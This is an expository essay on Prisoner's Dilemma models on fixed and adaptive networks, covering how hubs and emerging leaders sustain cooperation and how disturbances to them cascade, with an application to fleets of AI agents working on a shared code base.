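# Highly connected cooperators and cascading failure: what the Prisoner's Dilemma on adapting networks predicts for fleets of AI agents

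## The Prisoner's Dilemma on a network

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by taking advantage of the other, but both end up worse off if both do so than if neither does. The network version models a population in which each agent plays the game repeatedly with a few partners and copies whoever nearby seems to be doing well. Biologists, physicists and economists have used such models for more than thirty years to study how cooperation can survive among self-interested agents.

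The models also offer a way to think about fleets of AI agents. In a fleet of a few hundred agents working on one large code base, each agent can spend part of its time budget testing its changes and documenting them for the agents that build on them, or it can skip that work and rely on the care the others take. An agent that spends time to benefit its partners is a cooperator, and one that takes the benefit without giving any is a defector. Suppose most of the fleet cooperates, largely because most agents follow or rely on a few well-connected ones. Would the others keep cooperating if one of those few started to defect, or crashed?

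*Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2005) simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma whose players could drop unsatisfactory partners. A few high-earning cooperators, the leaders, sustained a cooperative majority, and disturbances to those leaders set off cascades through the network. This is some reason to worry about fleets of AI agents, but whether anything similar should happen in them depends on the game's assumptions.

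### The payoffs

Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each earns the reward R. If both defect, each earns the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S). So both players defect and earn P each, although each would have earned R if both had cooperated.

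Most studies on networks boil the four payoffs down to one adjustable number, b:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = b, with b > 1 | P = 0 |

Setting P to zero makes this a borderline case because both choices earn nothing against a defector, so defection is no longer strictly better. Szabó and Fáth's *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the usual name for this case, the "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma, and notes that one-sided exploitation also becomes an equilibrium, since the exploited player gains nothing by switching. Some authors therefore set P slightly above zero. According to May's *Necessity and Chance*, this changes none of the qualitative findings for players on a grid.

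### Why defection wins when everyone meets everyone

In a well-mixed population, any agent is equally likely to meet any other. Let x be the share of cooperators and let each agent play z games. A cooperator then earns zx on average and a defector earns bzx. The replicator equation, the standard description of how strategies spread, makes a strategy grow in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average. Here it comes to one line:

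dx/dt = x(1 − x)(U_C − U_D) = −(b − 1) z x²(1 − x)

U_C and U_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The right-hand side is negative for any mixture of the two, so cooperators always decline. With 60% cooperators, eight games each and b = 1.5, a cooperator earns 4.8 and a defector 7.2.

Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, derive the same outcome without the simplified payoffs. They use the donation game, a version of the dilemma in which a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit. Cooperation also dies out when agents sometimes imitate a poorer player by mistake, as Szabó and Fáth show. This happens because everyone faces the same mix of partners, and a defector earns b times as much from that mix as a cooperator does.

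### What changes when agents meet only their neighbours

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the players on a square grid, or lattice. Each player played against the eight neighbours around it and added up its earnings. Then all players updated at once, each copying the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. Although the players had no memory or foresight, cooperation survived over a wide range of b.

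A small cluster shows why. Put a 3×3 block of cooperators in a sea of defectors. The payoffs in and around it are as follows, with cooperators in square brackets:

```
  b    2b    3b    2b    b
 2b   [3]   [5]   [3]   2b
 3b   [5]   [8]   [5]   3b
 2b   [3]   [5]   [3]   2b
  b    2b    3b    2b    b
```

The centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. A cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5, and one at a corner earns 3. The best-placed defectors touch three cooperators and earn 3b. At b = 1.5 that is 4.5, less than the 5 earned by the cooperator next door, so the defectors along the sides switch to cooperating and the block grows. The block grows as long as 3b < 5, or b < 5/3. Between b = 5/3 and b = 8/3 it neither grows nor shrinks, because the other cooperators all border the centre, which earns more than any defector. A lone cooperator earns 0 while its neighbours earn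 b, so it switches to defecting after one round.

Nowak and May's thresholds are a little higher because in their main version each player also played against itself, which gives every cooperator one extra point. Each member of a 2×2 block then scores 4 instead of 3, while an outside defector scores 2b, so the block grows when b is below 2 rather than 1.5. May reports that for b between 1.8 and 2, clusters of cooperators grow into defector territory while clusters of defectors grow into cooperator territory. The pattern keeps changing, but the share of cooperators stays around 0.318 from almost any starting point.

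A block of cooperators that can survive still has to form. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, reran the lattice game without self-play on 10,000 agents, half of them cooperators at the start, 1,000 times for each value of b. The share of cooperators was about 0.43 at b = 1.60 and 0.21 at 1.65, but fell to about 0.0002 at 1.67, just past 5/3. Intact 3×3 blocks remain stable well beyond that point, but they are very rare in a random starting pattern, and no smaller or more ragged cluster survives.

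Segovia-Martin also tried a network in which every agent again had eight partners, but chosen at random, so that compact blocks could not form. Cooperation fell at lower values of b than on the first network, dropping to 0.19 at b = 1.45. At high b, the surviving cooperators mostly formed small stars, each with one cooperator at the centre and its eight cooperating partners around it. Each outer member earns only 1, less than the defectors next to it, and keeps cooperating only because it can see that the centre earns 8. On both networks, the last groups of cooperators usually contain one agent whose neighbours all cooperate, and the others keep cooperating by copying it.

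This makes the centre a weak point. If the centre of the 3×3 block defects at b = 1.8, it earns 8 × 1.8 = 14.4, and all eight neighbours still copy it, so they defect in the next round. If the centre is deleted instead, the best-paid remaining cooperator earns 4, while defectors outside the block earn up to 5.4, so the eight copy the defectors. The block disappears in both cases.

### Two copying rules

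Everything so far has used the rule "copy the richest neighbour". It is deterministic: an agent looks at all its neighbours and takes the strategy of the top earner if that agent earns more than it does. The main alternative is "copy a random richer neighbour with probability proportional to the payoff gap". An agent i draws one neighbour j at random and compares payoffs. If j earns no more, nothing happens. If j earns more, i copies it with probability

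p = (U_j − U_i) / Φ

where Φ is a constant large enough to keep p at or below 1. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use the larger of the two agents' numbers of partners, multiplied (for the payoffs above) by b. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, which makes it the natural baseline for asking what the network itself contributes.

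The difference matters a good deal for the 3×3 block. At b = 1.5, Φ is 12. A defector earning 4.5 beside the middle of a side always switched to cooperation before. Now it must first draw the one neighbour that earns 5, which has a one in eight chance, and it then copies that neighbour with a probability of about 4%. A corner cooperator was safe before because the centre was one of its neighbours. Now a high-earning cooperator protects a neighbour only in rounds when that neighbour draws it, so a corner cooperator that draws a defector earning 4.5 switches with a probability of 12.5%.

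Roca and colleagues found that the lattice stops helping cooperation at about b = 1.7 when agents copy the richest neighbour, but at about 1.15 under the payoff-gap rule. May had reported that the essential conclusions survive when winning becomes partly a matter of chance. Cooperators and defectors may well still coexist under many rules, but the lattice effect is hard to call robust when the range of b over which it helps cooperation shrinks in width from about 0.7 to 0.15. Any claim that a network "supports cooperation" therefore needs to specify the copying rule.

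Both rules also stand in for learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes imitation as a simplified picture of how people learn. It contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning, in which an agent scores its own actions by their results and does not need to look at its neighbours.

### Uneven networks and two ways of counting payoff

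An agent's degree is the number of partners it has. On the lattice every degree is eight, which leaves no room for a hub, an agent whose degree is far above the average. Two other kinds of network come up constantly in this literature:

- In a **random network**, chance alone decides which pairs are linked. Degrees follow a Poisson distribution and cluster around the average. If the average is 8, an agent with 40 partners practically never occurs.
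- In a **scale-free network**, the share of agents with degree k falls off as a power of k. With an exponent of 3, for example, doubling the degree makes agents eight times rarer. That is slow enough for a few very large hubs to exist alongside a mass of agents with few partners.

Real social networks are often less uneven than the scale-free networks popular with modellers. Eguíluz and colleagues cite measurements in which the number of contacts per person varies within a fairly narrow range.

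When agents have different numbers of partners, who copies whom can depend on how success is measured. Accumulated payoff is the sum over all partners, and average payoff is that sum divided by the number of partners. For example, suppose b = 1.5 and a cooperating hub with 100 partners, 30 of which cooperate, is connected to a defector with 4 partners, 3 of which cooperate. The hub accumulates 30 and the defector 4.5, so the defector would copy the hub and start cooperating. The hub's average payoff is 0.3 and the defector's is 1.125, so if agents compared averages, the hub would copy the defector.

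Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, show that the choice between accumulated and average payoff hardly matters when all agents have the same degree, since it only changes how strongly payoffs influence copying. On uneven networks, averaging can completely remove the advantage that the network structure gives cooperation. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) adds that the gap between the two methods narrows as the average degree rises, and that agents with few partners matter much more for the spread of cooperation under average payoff. The finding that hubs sustain cooperation holds mainly under accumulated payoff.

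*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* points out that adding the same constant to every payoff can change the results when payoffs are accumulated, but not when they are averaged. Suppose maintaining a link subtracts 0.5 from a player's payoff each round. The dilemma between any two players is unchanged, but the hub's total drops from 30 to −20 while the defector's drops from 4.5 to 2.5, so the hub is no longer worth copying. The zeros in the payoff table, which are harmless on a lattice, therefore imply that a player loses nothing by keeping a link with a defector.

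Neither method is obviously right for AI agents. If operators copy the agent that completes the most tasks, they are using something like accumulated payoff. Copying the agent with the best success rate uses an average instead, so having many partners gives no advantage in itself.

### Playing, copying and depending

A line between two agents in a diagram can represent at least three relations. The two agents may play the game with each other, so that each one's choice affects the other's payoff. One may copy the other, which requires only seeing the other's strategy and results. Or one may depend on the other, meaning that it stops working when the other does. In the code-base example, an agent plays with the agents that build on its changes, copies another when it adopts that agent's working habits, and depends on the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the tasks.

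Nowak and May's lattice uses the same links for playing and copying, as most later models do. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) instead fixes the playing network, a lattice on which each agent has eight partners, and varies only who can observe and imitate whom. When the playing and copying networks are identical, selection favours cooperation once its benefit is more than 20.44 times its cost. This threshold stays the same if every agent's copying links are cut to six or four, but falls if the copying links are distributed unevenly. By contrast, earlier work on the same measure had found that greater unevenness made cooperation harder when the playing and copying links were the same.

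The figure of 20.44 is a poor guide to b in the lattice game, since Zhao and colleagues use average payoffs, start from a single cooperator and let payoffs influence copying only very slightly. But the comparison does show that "highly connected" is an incomplete description, because an agent that many others watch can affect cooperation quite differently from one that many others play with.

The idea of dependence comes from another branch of network science. In *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) distinguish connectivity links, through which nodes work together, from dependency links, through which the failure of one node brings down another. Their example is companies that trade with each other, some of which share an owner. A company can usually survive losing one trading partner, but if it goes bankrupt, the owner's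 other companies can fail too.

In their model, some nodes fail at random and cut others off from the main body of the network. Nodes that depend on the lost ones fail too, which cuts off still more, and so on. By their formula, a random network with an average of four connectivity links per node collapses abruptly rather than gradually once more than half its nodes have a dependency partner. Scale-free networks withstand random failures better than random networks when there are only connectivity links, but worse when dependencies are dense.

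That model has no choices, payoffs, temptation or imitation. If an orchestrator crashes and two hundred agents sit idle, none of them has defected, and a higher reward for cooperating would not get them working again. The game models describe how agents play and copy each other, so they can help when a prominent agent starts cutting corners and others follow. We need different evidence for outages in which one agent's failure stops the agents that depend on it, and for common-cause failures, in which many agents stop at once because they share a model or provider.

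## How highly connected cooperators sustain cooperation on a fixed network

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco replaced the lattice with a network that has hubs. Cooperation survived at levels of temptation to defect that eliminate it when everyone has the same number of partners. Much of the later work on how hubs protect cooperation builds on their paper, *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*.

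Santos and Pacheco built scale-free networks with the Barabási–Albert model, which starts with a few agents and adds the others one at a time. Each new agent links to a fixed number of existing agents, chosen with a probability proportional to the number of partners they already have, so an agent with 40 partners is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 4. The oldest agents become the hubs, and many of them are linked to one another. Santos and Pacheco made a random half of the agents cooperators, used accumulated payoffs and the payoff-gap rule, and kept the links fixed as strategies spread.

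Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, ran nearly the same model on 10,000 agents with four partners on average. Cooperators dominated for every b between 1 and 2. On regular networks, where all agents have the same degree, cooperation practically disappears at a b of roughly 1.2, close to the limit of 1.15 that Roca and colleagues found for the lattice under this copying rule. Population size matters little. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, saw the same pattern with up to 100,000 agents, though chance makes it less clear when there are only about a hundred.

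### Two hubs that play with each other

Under accumulated payoffs, a hub with many cooperating partners earns more than any defector with only a few partners, but a defecting hub can earn more than a cooperating one. Suppose two hubs play each other, each has 20 partners, everyone else has 4, and b = 1.5. One hub cooperates and the other defects, and each has 15 cooperating partners. The cooperating hub earns 15 and the defecting hub earns 22.5, so at this point defection looks like the better strategy for a hub.

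The small partners also copy, however. A cooperator next to the defecting hub earns 3 if its other three partners all cooperate. In each round, it has a one in four chance of comparing itself with the hub, and if it does, it copies the hub with a probability of (22.5 − 3)/30, or 65%. It therefore has a 16% chance of switching to defection in each round. The defecting hub has 14 small cooperating partners (the fifteenth is the other hub). About two of them switch in the first round, and each switch lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5. If nothing else influences these partners, the hub has about 9 cooperating partners left after four rounds. It then earns 13.5, less than the cooperating hub's 15.

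Copying has the opposite effect around the cooperating hub. A small defector that earns 3 has a 10% chance per round of copying the hub, and each one that does adds 1 to the hub's income. If two of them switch, the cooperating hub earns 17, and the defecting hub falls behind once it is down to 11 cooperating partners. In general, the cooperating hub earns more when it has more than b times as many cooperating partners as the defecting hub.

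This only works if the cooperating hub doesn't switch to defection in the meantime. Under the payoff-gap rule it seldom does, because it compares itself with one random partner per round. In 19 cases out of 20 it draws a small partner, which can't earn more than 6, so it doesn't switch. If it draws the defecting hub, it switches with a probability of (22.5 − 15)/30, or 25%. The chance of switching is therefore 1.25% in the first round, and it shrinks as the defecting hub's payoff falls. Over the whole episode, the total chance is about 2%.

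The outcome would be different if players always copied their richest neighbour. The cooperating hub would see a neighbour earning 22.5 and defect at once. Its small partners would defect one round later, because in the first round they would still see the hub earning 15 as a cooperator. After two rounds, nobody around either hub would cooperate. The argument for cooperating hubs therefore depends on slow and partly random copying as well as high degree.

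Falling behind also doesn't make the defecting hub cooperate straight away. When it earns 13.5 and the cooperating hub earns 15, it has only a 0.25% chance per round of drawing the cooperating hub and copying it. Even if it drops to 4 cooperating partners and the other hub earns 19, the chance is only about 2%. When it finally switches, it earns 4 as a cooperator. This is enough to win back small defectors that have no other cooperating partner, since they earn 1.5. But if all its small partners had already defected, it would earn 1 and win back none of them. Recovery therefore needs a few of the hub's small partners to keep cooperating while it defects, which is plausible on a large network where they have other partners to copy.

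This can be slow. In one simulation by Szolnoki and colleagues, run at b = 1.5, the last defecting hub took around 16,000 steps to switch to cooperation. Each agent had on average one chance to copy per step. After the hub switched, the defectors around it soon did too, and the share of cooperators rose quickly to a stable level.

### The cooperator core

The two-hub argument explains how cooperators can take over the hubs. To find out where cooperation persists after that, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, tracked individual agents in simulations of Barabási–Albert and random networks, each with 4,000 agents who had four partners on average. They let the simulations settle for at least 5,000 rounds, then followed each agent for another 10,000. Some agents cooperated throughout ("pure cooperators"), some defected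 throughout, and the rest kept switching. Over a wide range of b, the switchers were the largest group, so the share of cooperators can stay steady while many agents change strategy.

On the scale-free networks, the pure cooperators always formed one connected cluster, the cooperator core, which included the hubs. On the random networks, they usually formed several separate clusters. A cluster is safe if no member ever has a reason to copy an outsider. A member with m cooperating partners earns at least m, while an outside defector with n cooperating partners earns bn, so the member is safe as long as n is no more than m/b. At b = 1.5, a hub with 15 cooperating partners is safe from any defector that exploits up to 10 cooperators, while a member with 3 is safe only from defectors that exploit up to 2.

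This explains why the core shrinks from the outside. As b rises, its poorly connected members start switching between cooperation and defection, while the hubs remain in the core. The decline is gradual on scale-free networks, which still had a core in every run when b was above 2. It is abrupt on random networks, where several small clusters each have an exposed edge. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* reports that on Barabási–Albert networks with b above 1.7, all agents above a certain degree were pure cooperators and practically none below it were. In that range, the initial share of cooperators made very little difference.

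Because of the core, the level of cooperation can depend on past as well as current values of the temptation b. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) raised and lowered b very slowly in simulations. If b stayed below a tipping point, cooperation fell and recovered along the same path. If b passed that point, recovery lagged as b came back down, on both random and scale-free networks. They trace the lag to which agents had become fixed as cooperators and the clusters those agents formed.

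Cooperation depends partly on the hubs' links to each other. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) shuffled the links of Barabási–Albert networks so that every agent kept its degree but got random partners. Cooperation was lower than on the original networks but still higher than on random networks. There were fewer pure cooperators, and they sometimes split into more than one cluster. For b between 1.2 and 1.9, most agents kept switching strategies. Santos and colleagues made the same comparison and also found more cooperation when the hubs had their original links to each other.

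Poncela and colleagues also give a simple calculation that shows why cooperators need to hold the most connected positions. Suppose partners are random, so that the same fraction q of everyone's partners cooperate. A cooperator with k partners earns qk, and a defector with k partners earns bqk. A defector therefore copies a cooperating partner only if that partner has more than b times as many partners as the defector has. At b = 1.5, a defector with 20 partners copies only cooperators with at least 31, while a cooperator with 20 partners can copy defectors with as few as 14. The largest hubs have no partners with enough connections to make them switch from defection, so they stay defectors if they start that way.

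In this calculation, cooperation can only spread from agents with many partners to agents with far fewer. Cooperation survived when all agents with more than a certain number of partners started as cooperators and everyone else started as defectors. The calculation did not match simulations that started from a random mixture of cooperators and defectors.

On some networks, a few cooperating hubs can spread cooperation to everyone. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Conditions of Scale-free Networks for Cooperation to Evolve*, used Apollonian networks, which grow from a triangle. Each new agent goes inside an existing triangle and links to its three corners, which creates three smaller triangles for later agents. They started networks of 10,000 agents with only the three or four largest hubs cooperating. When b was below 2, the whole population ended up cooperating.

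The payoffs in the first few rounds help explain this. Three cooperating hubs that play with each other earn 2 each. A defector connected to only one of these hubs earns b, so it has a reason to copy that hub as long as b is below 2. Defectors that play with all three hubs earn 3b, but a hub with very many partners rarely picks one of them as a candidate to copy, and when it does, it copies the defector with only a tiny probability.

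Yang and colleagues attribute much of the result to a degree-skeleton, in which every agent except the largest hub has at least one partner with more partners than itself. Cooperation can then spread from the hubs to everyone else without meeting a local hub that keeps defecting. Adding such a skeleton to random scale-free networks raised cooperation almost to the Barabási–Albert level and merged separate clusters of pure cooperators. Preserving only the links among the four largest hubs while shuffling the rest did not help. The finding that three or four hubs suffice therefore applies to a very orderly network, in which nearly everyone has a short path of ever larger partners up to a cooperating hub.

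### Averaging payoffs and paying for links

The two-hub example used accumulated payoffs and free links. The table below changes these assumptions but keeps everyone's partners and strategies the same. The small defector has four partners, three of which cooperate.

| Way of counting at b = 1.5 | Cooperating hub (15 of 20 partners cooperate) | Defecting hub (15 of 20) | Small defector (3 of 4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
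| Accumulated payoff | 15 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Average payoff | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Accumulated, each link costs 0.3 | 9 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Accumulated, each link costs 1 | −5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging doesn't affect the contest between the two hubs, since both hubs' payoffs are divided by 20. The defecting hub still falls behind when it has 9 cooperating partners left. But averaging makes the small defectors a threat to the cooperating hub, which they weren't before. If its four small defecting partners all match the one in the table, five of its 20 partners now earn more than it does. Its chance of switching to defection rises from 1.25% to 6.25% per round, and the small defectors no longer have any reason to copy it.

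Szolnoki and colleagues varied the mix of accumulated and average payoffs by giving each agent αP + (1 − α)P/k, where P is its accumulated payoff, k its degree and α a number between 0 and 1. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. With pure averages (α = 0), it practically disappeared for b above 1.2, much as on regular networks.

Cooperators kept most of the hubs until α was almost zero. In the example, the cooperating hub earns more than the small defector once α, the weight on the total, exceeds about 0.035. Near α = 0, however, the hubs changed strategy far more often, and Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that these repeated losses to defectors stopped the hubs from spreading cooperation. At α = 0, the direction of copying reversed, and only agents with few partners passed their strategies on.

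A cost per link has a similar effect through a different mechanism. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted a cost h from every payoff, so mutual cooperation earns 1 − h and a cooperator facing a defector loses h. He compared Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 agents with random networks of the same size in which every agent has exactly eight partners. On the equal-degree networks, h made no difference because every agent had the same total cost.

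On the scale-free networks, the benefit of the hubs began to fade at h = 0.24. At h = 0.3, these networks still produced more cooperation than the equal-degree networks, but only for b up to 1.4. That limit fell to 1.1 at h = 0.6, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. Above h = 0.24, agents with more partners earned less on average, and hubs changed strategy more often than agents with few partners.

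In the two-hub example, the cooperating hub earns less than the small defector only when h exceeds about 0.66. Masuda's threshold is lower, presumably because a typical hub in his simulations had fewer than 15 cooperators among every 20 partners. Assuming h is zero is hard to defend for a fleet of AI agents, because each additional partner gives a hub more messages to read and more changes to check, whether or not that partner cooperates.

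At very high costs (h around 2 or more), about half the agents were still cooperating after 5,000 rounds because the small agents had hardly changed from their random starting strategies. This result is therefore not evidence that the scale-free network sustains cooperation. Some runs stayed in this state for more than 300,000 rounds, though Masuda expects cooperation to decline eventually.

### Scale-free networks with little cooperation

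Several studies kept the hubs and still found little cooperation. Each changes something that the two-hub argument depends on.

Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, rearranged the links in Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 agents without changing any agent's degree. They measured how strongly hubs linked to each other by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, adding up the products and dividing by the largest possible sum. A value near 1 means that hubs link to hubs almost as much as they can. Cooperation was highest at values between 0.35 and 0.45 and low near 1, where most hubs defected.

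They blame the direct links between hubs, through which a defecting hub can convert a cooperating one. In their small illustration with two hubs, the cooperating hub copies the defecting one with a probability of 0.207 once it has drawn it. Their numbers imply five partners per hub, so the chance per round is about 4%, higher than the 1.25% in the example with 20 partners. This is hard to square with the finding that shuffling away the links between hubs reduces cooperation, unless such links help only up to a point. That seems likely to me to be the right reading

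A defecting hub loses its payoff when its partners with few connections switch to defection, and a hub connected mostly to other hubs has few such partners.

A different copying rule can have the same effect. In Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues (2014), *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks*, each agent compares the average payoff of all cooperators in its neighbourhood, itself included, with that of all defectors, and adopts the better strategy. Payoffs build up over multiple rounds, sometimes 30 or more, before they reset to zero. Cooperators no longer concentrated on the hubs, and at b = 1.9 cooperation was close to zero on Barabási–Albert networks but fairly high on random networks and on small-world networks, which are regular networks with a few links rewired at random.

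The copying rule explains this result, since the scale-free network still ranked first when the same payoff memory was added to Santos and Pacheco's rule. The level of temptation also matters. At b = 1.5, the scale-free networks did well even under the new rule. Zhang and colleagues studied this question partly because an experiment with human players had found no benefit from uneven networks.

The hub effect also depends on agents playing with and copying only their direct partners. Inaba and Akiyama (2022), in *Effect of expanding learning scope on the evolution of cooperation*, relaxed both restrictions in a public goods game, a group version of the dilemma. Cooperators pay into a pot, which is multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among four players, whether or not they paid. When the factor was 3 and agents were limited to direct partners, 88.6% cooperated. When agents could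 also play with their partners' partners, the figure fell to 0.5%, because defectors outside the group around a cooperating hub could play with its members.

When agents could copy at that distance but still played only with direct partners, cooperation fell to 28.8%. It rose back to 58.8% when they could copy agents up to five steps away, which on these networks means almost anyone, but agents with few partners then cooperated more than the hubs did. These agents copied the best earner in a small random sample, so the percentages don't carry over to the payoff-gap rule. Cooperation under that rule probably still depends on who can play with whom, since any defector who can play with the hub's followers can exploit them.

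Santos and Pacheco also assumed that half the population cooperated at the start. The simulations in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* instead began with 5,000 defectors and let agents occasionally switch strategy at random. With accumulated payoffs, cooperation still spread when the temptation to defect, b, was moderate. But when agents averaged eight partners and b exceeded 1.8, cooperators could fail to take over the hubs. Having more partners per agent also made it harder for cooperation to spread, because a lone cooperator then faces more defectors.

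The same simulations included a donation game with a benefit of b and a cost of b − 1, so a cooperator that meets a defector loses b − 1 instead of earning zero. Cooperation dropped sharply and survived only near b = 1.1. At b = 1.5 the cost is 0.5. The income of the established cooperating hub in the example falls only from 15 to 12.5, but a hub that starts to cooperate among 20 defectors now earns −10 instead of 0, so it may copy even a defector that earns nothing. Santos and colleagues likewise found that on scale-free networks a negative sucker's payoff (the payoff for cooperating with a defector) threatens cooperation more than a high temptation does. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues report that their cores survive a very small negative value, so the weak version of the dilemma, which sets this payoff to zero, is a fair approximation only when the true value is very close to zero.

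Hubs help less when everyone has many partners and the population starts to resemble a well-mixed one. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts found in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* that cooperation could not survive on fixed, uneven networks with high average connectivity, but did survive when agents could change their partners.

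## How leaders emerge when agents can change partners

In the simulations described so far, the network had hubs from the start. The simulations in *Cooperation, adaptation and the emergence of leadership* (Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, 2001) started instead with a random network, which has no hubs, and let dissatisfied defectors replace some of their partners. A few cooperators ended up with many more partners than anyone else, and nearly the whole population cooperated.

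This happened even though every agent copied its richest neighbour. On a fixed network, that rule makes a cooperating hub defect as soon as it plays with a richer defecting hub. But when agents can change partners, a successful defector tends to lose the partners it exploits, so it rarely becomes a hub.

### The rules

Eguíluz and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a random network with eight partners each on average. A random 60% of the agents cooperate at first. Each round then has three steps:

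1. Each agent plays with all its partners, using the same strategy with each, and adds up its payoffs.
2. Each agent copies the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its partners. An agent that is itself the highest earner is "satisfied" and changes nothing. All other agents are "unsatisfied", even if their richest partner already uses the same strategy as they do.
3. An agent that has just copied a defector drops its link to that defector with probability p. It then links to a random agent from anywhere in the network.

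The probability p measures how easily agents can change partners. At p = 0 the network is fixed, and at p = 1 partners change as fast as strategies do. With p = 0.01, the simulations took about 1,000 rounds to settle, and with p = 1 they took about 10.

In the 2001 version, an unsatisfied defector could drop any of its defecting partners, each with probability p. At p = 0.5, one with six defecting partners would replace an average of three per round. Under the 2005 rule, it would drop at most one per round, with probability 0.5. The 2001 version also gave two defectors a payoff of 0.1 each instead of 0.

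These differences probably matter little. Zimmermann and colleagues got similar results when they let defectors drop only their richest defecting partner. Eguíluz and colleagues found no significant change when they varied the payoff for mutual defection between 0 and 0.1.

The model breaks only links between defectors because both sides want to leave. In their slides *Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma in an Adaptive Network*, Eguíluz, Zimmermann and San Miguel compare what each kind of pair earns together. Two cooperators earn 2, a cooperator and a defector earn b, and two defectors earn nothing. In a mixed pair, the cooperator would like to leave but the defector would like to stay, and the model keeps the link. The researchers expect that letting cooperators leave defectors would raise cooperation further.

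The model also assumes that a new partner always accepts. This is reasonable as long as links themselves don't reduce payoffs and a cooperator loses nothing by playing with a defector, because a new link then can't leave anyone worse off. If each link did reduce a player's payoff, a cooperator would have a reason to turn down a defector.

### An example with six agents

Eguíluz and colleagues illustrate the rules with six agents, here called A to F, at b = 1.3. C plays with A, D and E. B plays with D, E and F, and F also plays with A. F is the only defector and earns 2.6 from playing A and B. The cooperators A, B, C, D and E earn 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2 respectively.

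A, D and E all play with C, who earns the most, so they copy C and keep cooperating. B doesn't play with C, and its richest partner is F, so B copies F and switches to defection. In the published example, B also drops F and happens to draw A as its new partner.

The published example ends there, but the same rules determine what happens next. B now exploits A, D and E and earns 3.9, more than C's 3, so all three copy B and defect. C then has no cooperating partners, earns nothing and defects one round later, so the search for a new partner to exploit has ended all cooperation.

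If p is below 1, B may instead keep its link to F after copying F. The table shows one way the game can then continue, with the defectors' payoffs in bold.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | What changes after the round |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2.6** | B copies F and defects |
| 2 | 1 | **2.6** | 3 | 1 | 1 | **1.3** | F copies B, drops it and links to C |
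| 3 | 1 | **2.6** | 3 | 1 | 1 | **2.6** | F copies C and cooperates |
| 4 | 2 | **2.6** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Nothing |

F looked for a partner to exploit and found C, which had a higher payoff. F copied C and became its fourth cooperating partner, raising C's payoff from 3 to 4. If F had drawn D or E, it would have earned 2.6 from its two victims and remained a defector. That outcome is also stable, because all the victims also play with C, which earns 3.

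Collapse or stability depends on whether C earns more than the best-placed defector. In the first case, B found a third victim before C had gained any partners, and began to earn more than C.

### How searching defectors feed the leader

Suppose a defector on a large network earns 12 and its richest partner, another defector, earns 15. The first defector drops the second and draws a random agent. If it draws a cooperator that earns 6, it has a new partner to exploit. If it draws a cooperator that earns 40, it copies that cooperator in the next round and starts to cooperate. The cooperator now has one more cooperating partner and earns 41, so it is even more likely to out-earn the next defector that draws it.

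When a searching defector links to a leader that earns more than anyone else in the network, the leader gains one partner. Zimmermann and colleagues write this as K(t + 1) = K(t) + 1, where K is the leader's number of partners.

The leader gains more links than other agents because it keeps the partners it gets. Only links between defectors can break, so an agent never loses a partner as long as it cooperates. A defector searching for a new partner is no more likely to draw the leader than any other agent, unlike in the Barabási–Albert model, where new agents prefer partners who already have many links.

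Being copied strengthens a cooperator's position but weakens a successful defector's. When a defector's victims copy it, it earns nothing more from them, and its links to them become links between defectors, which can break. Under the 2005 rule, each former victim drops the defector it has just copied. Eguíluz and colleagues write that successful defectors become isolated because they are role models, and that their victims "run away".

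When most agents defect, their searches for new partners can create many links. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 agents are defectors and each replaces five partners in one round, which is possible under the 2001 rule at p = 1. Their 45,000 new links give every agent 4.5 new partners on average. Each defector also loses about five, but cooperators lose none. If one cooperator has a high enough payoff for its new partners to copy it, it can gain partners very quickly even though few other agents cooperate.

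One of the 2001 simulations, at b = 1.75 and p = 0.05, went through such a phase. After about 150 rounds, almost everyone defected, but one cooperator was still very rich. The defectors' searches brought it more and more partners, and by about round 200 cooperation was rising again.

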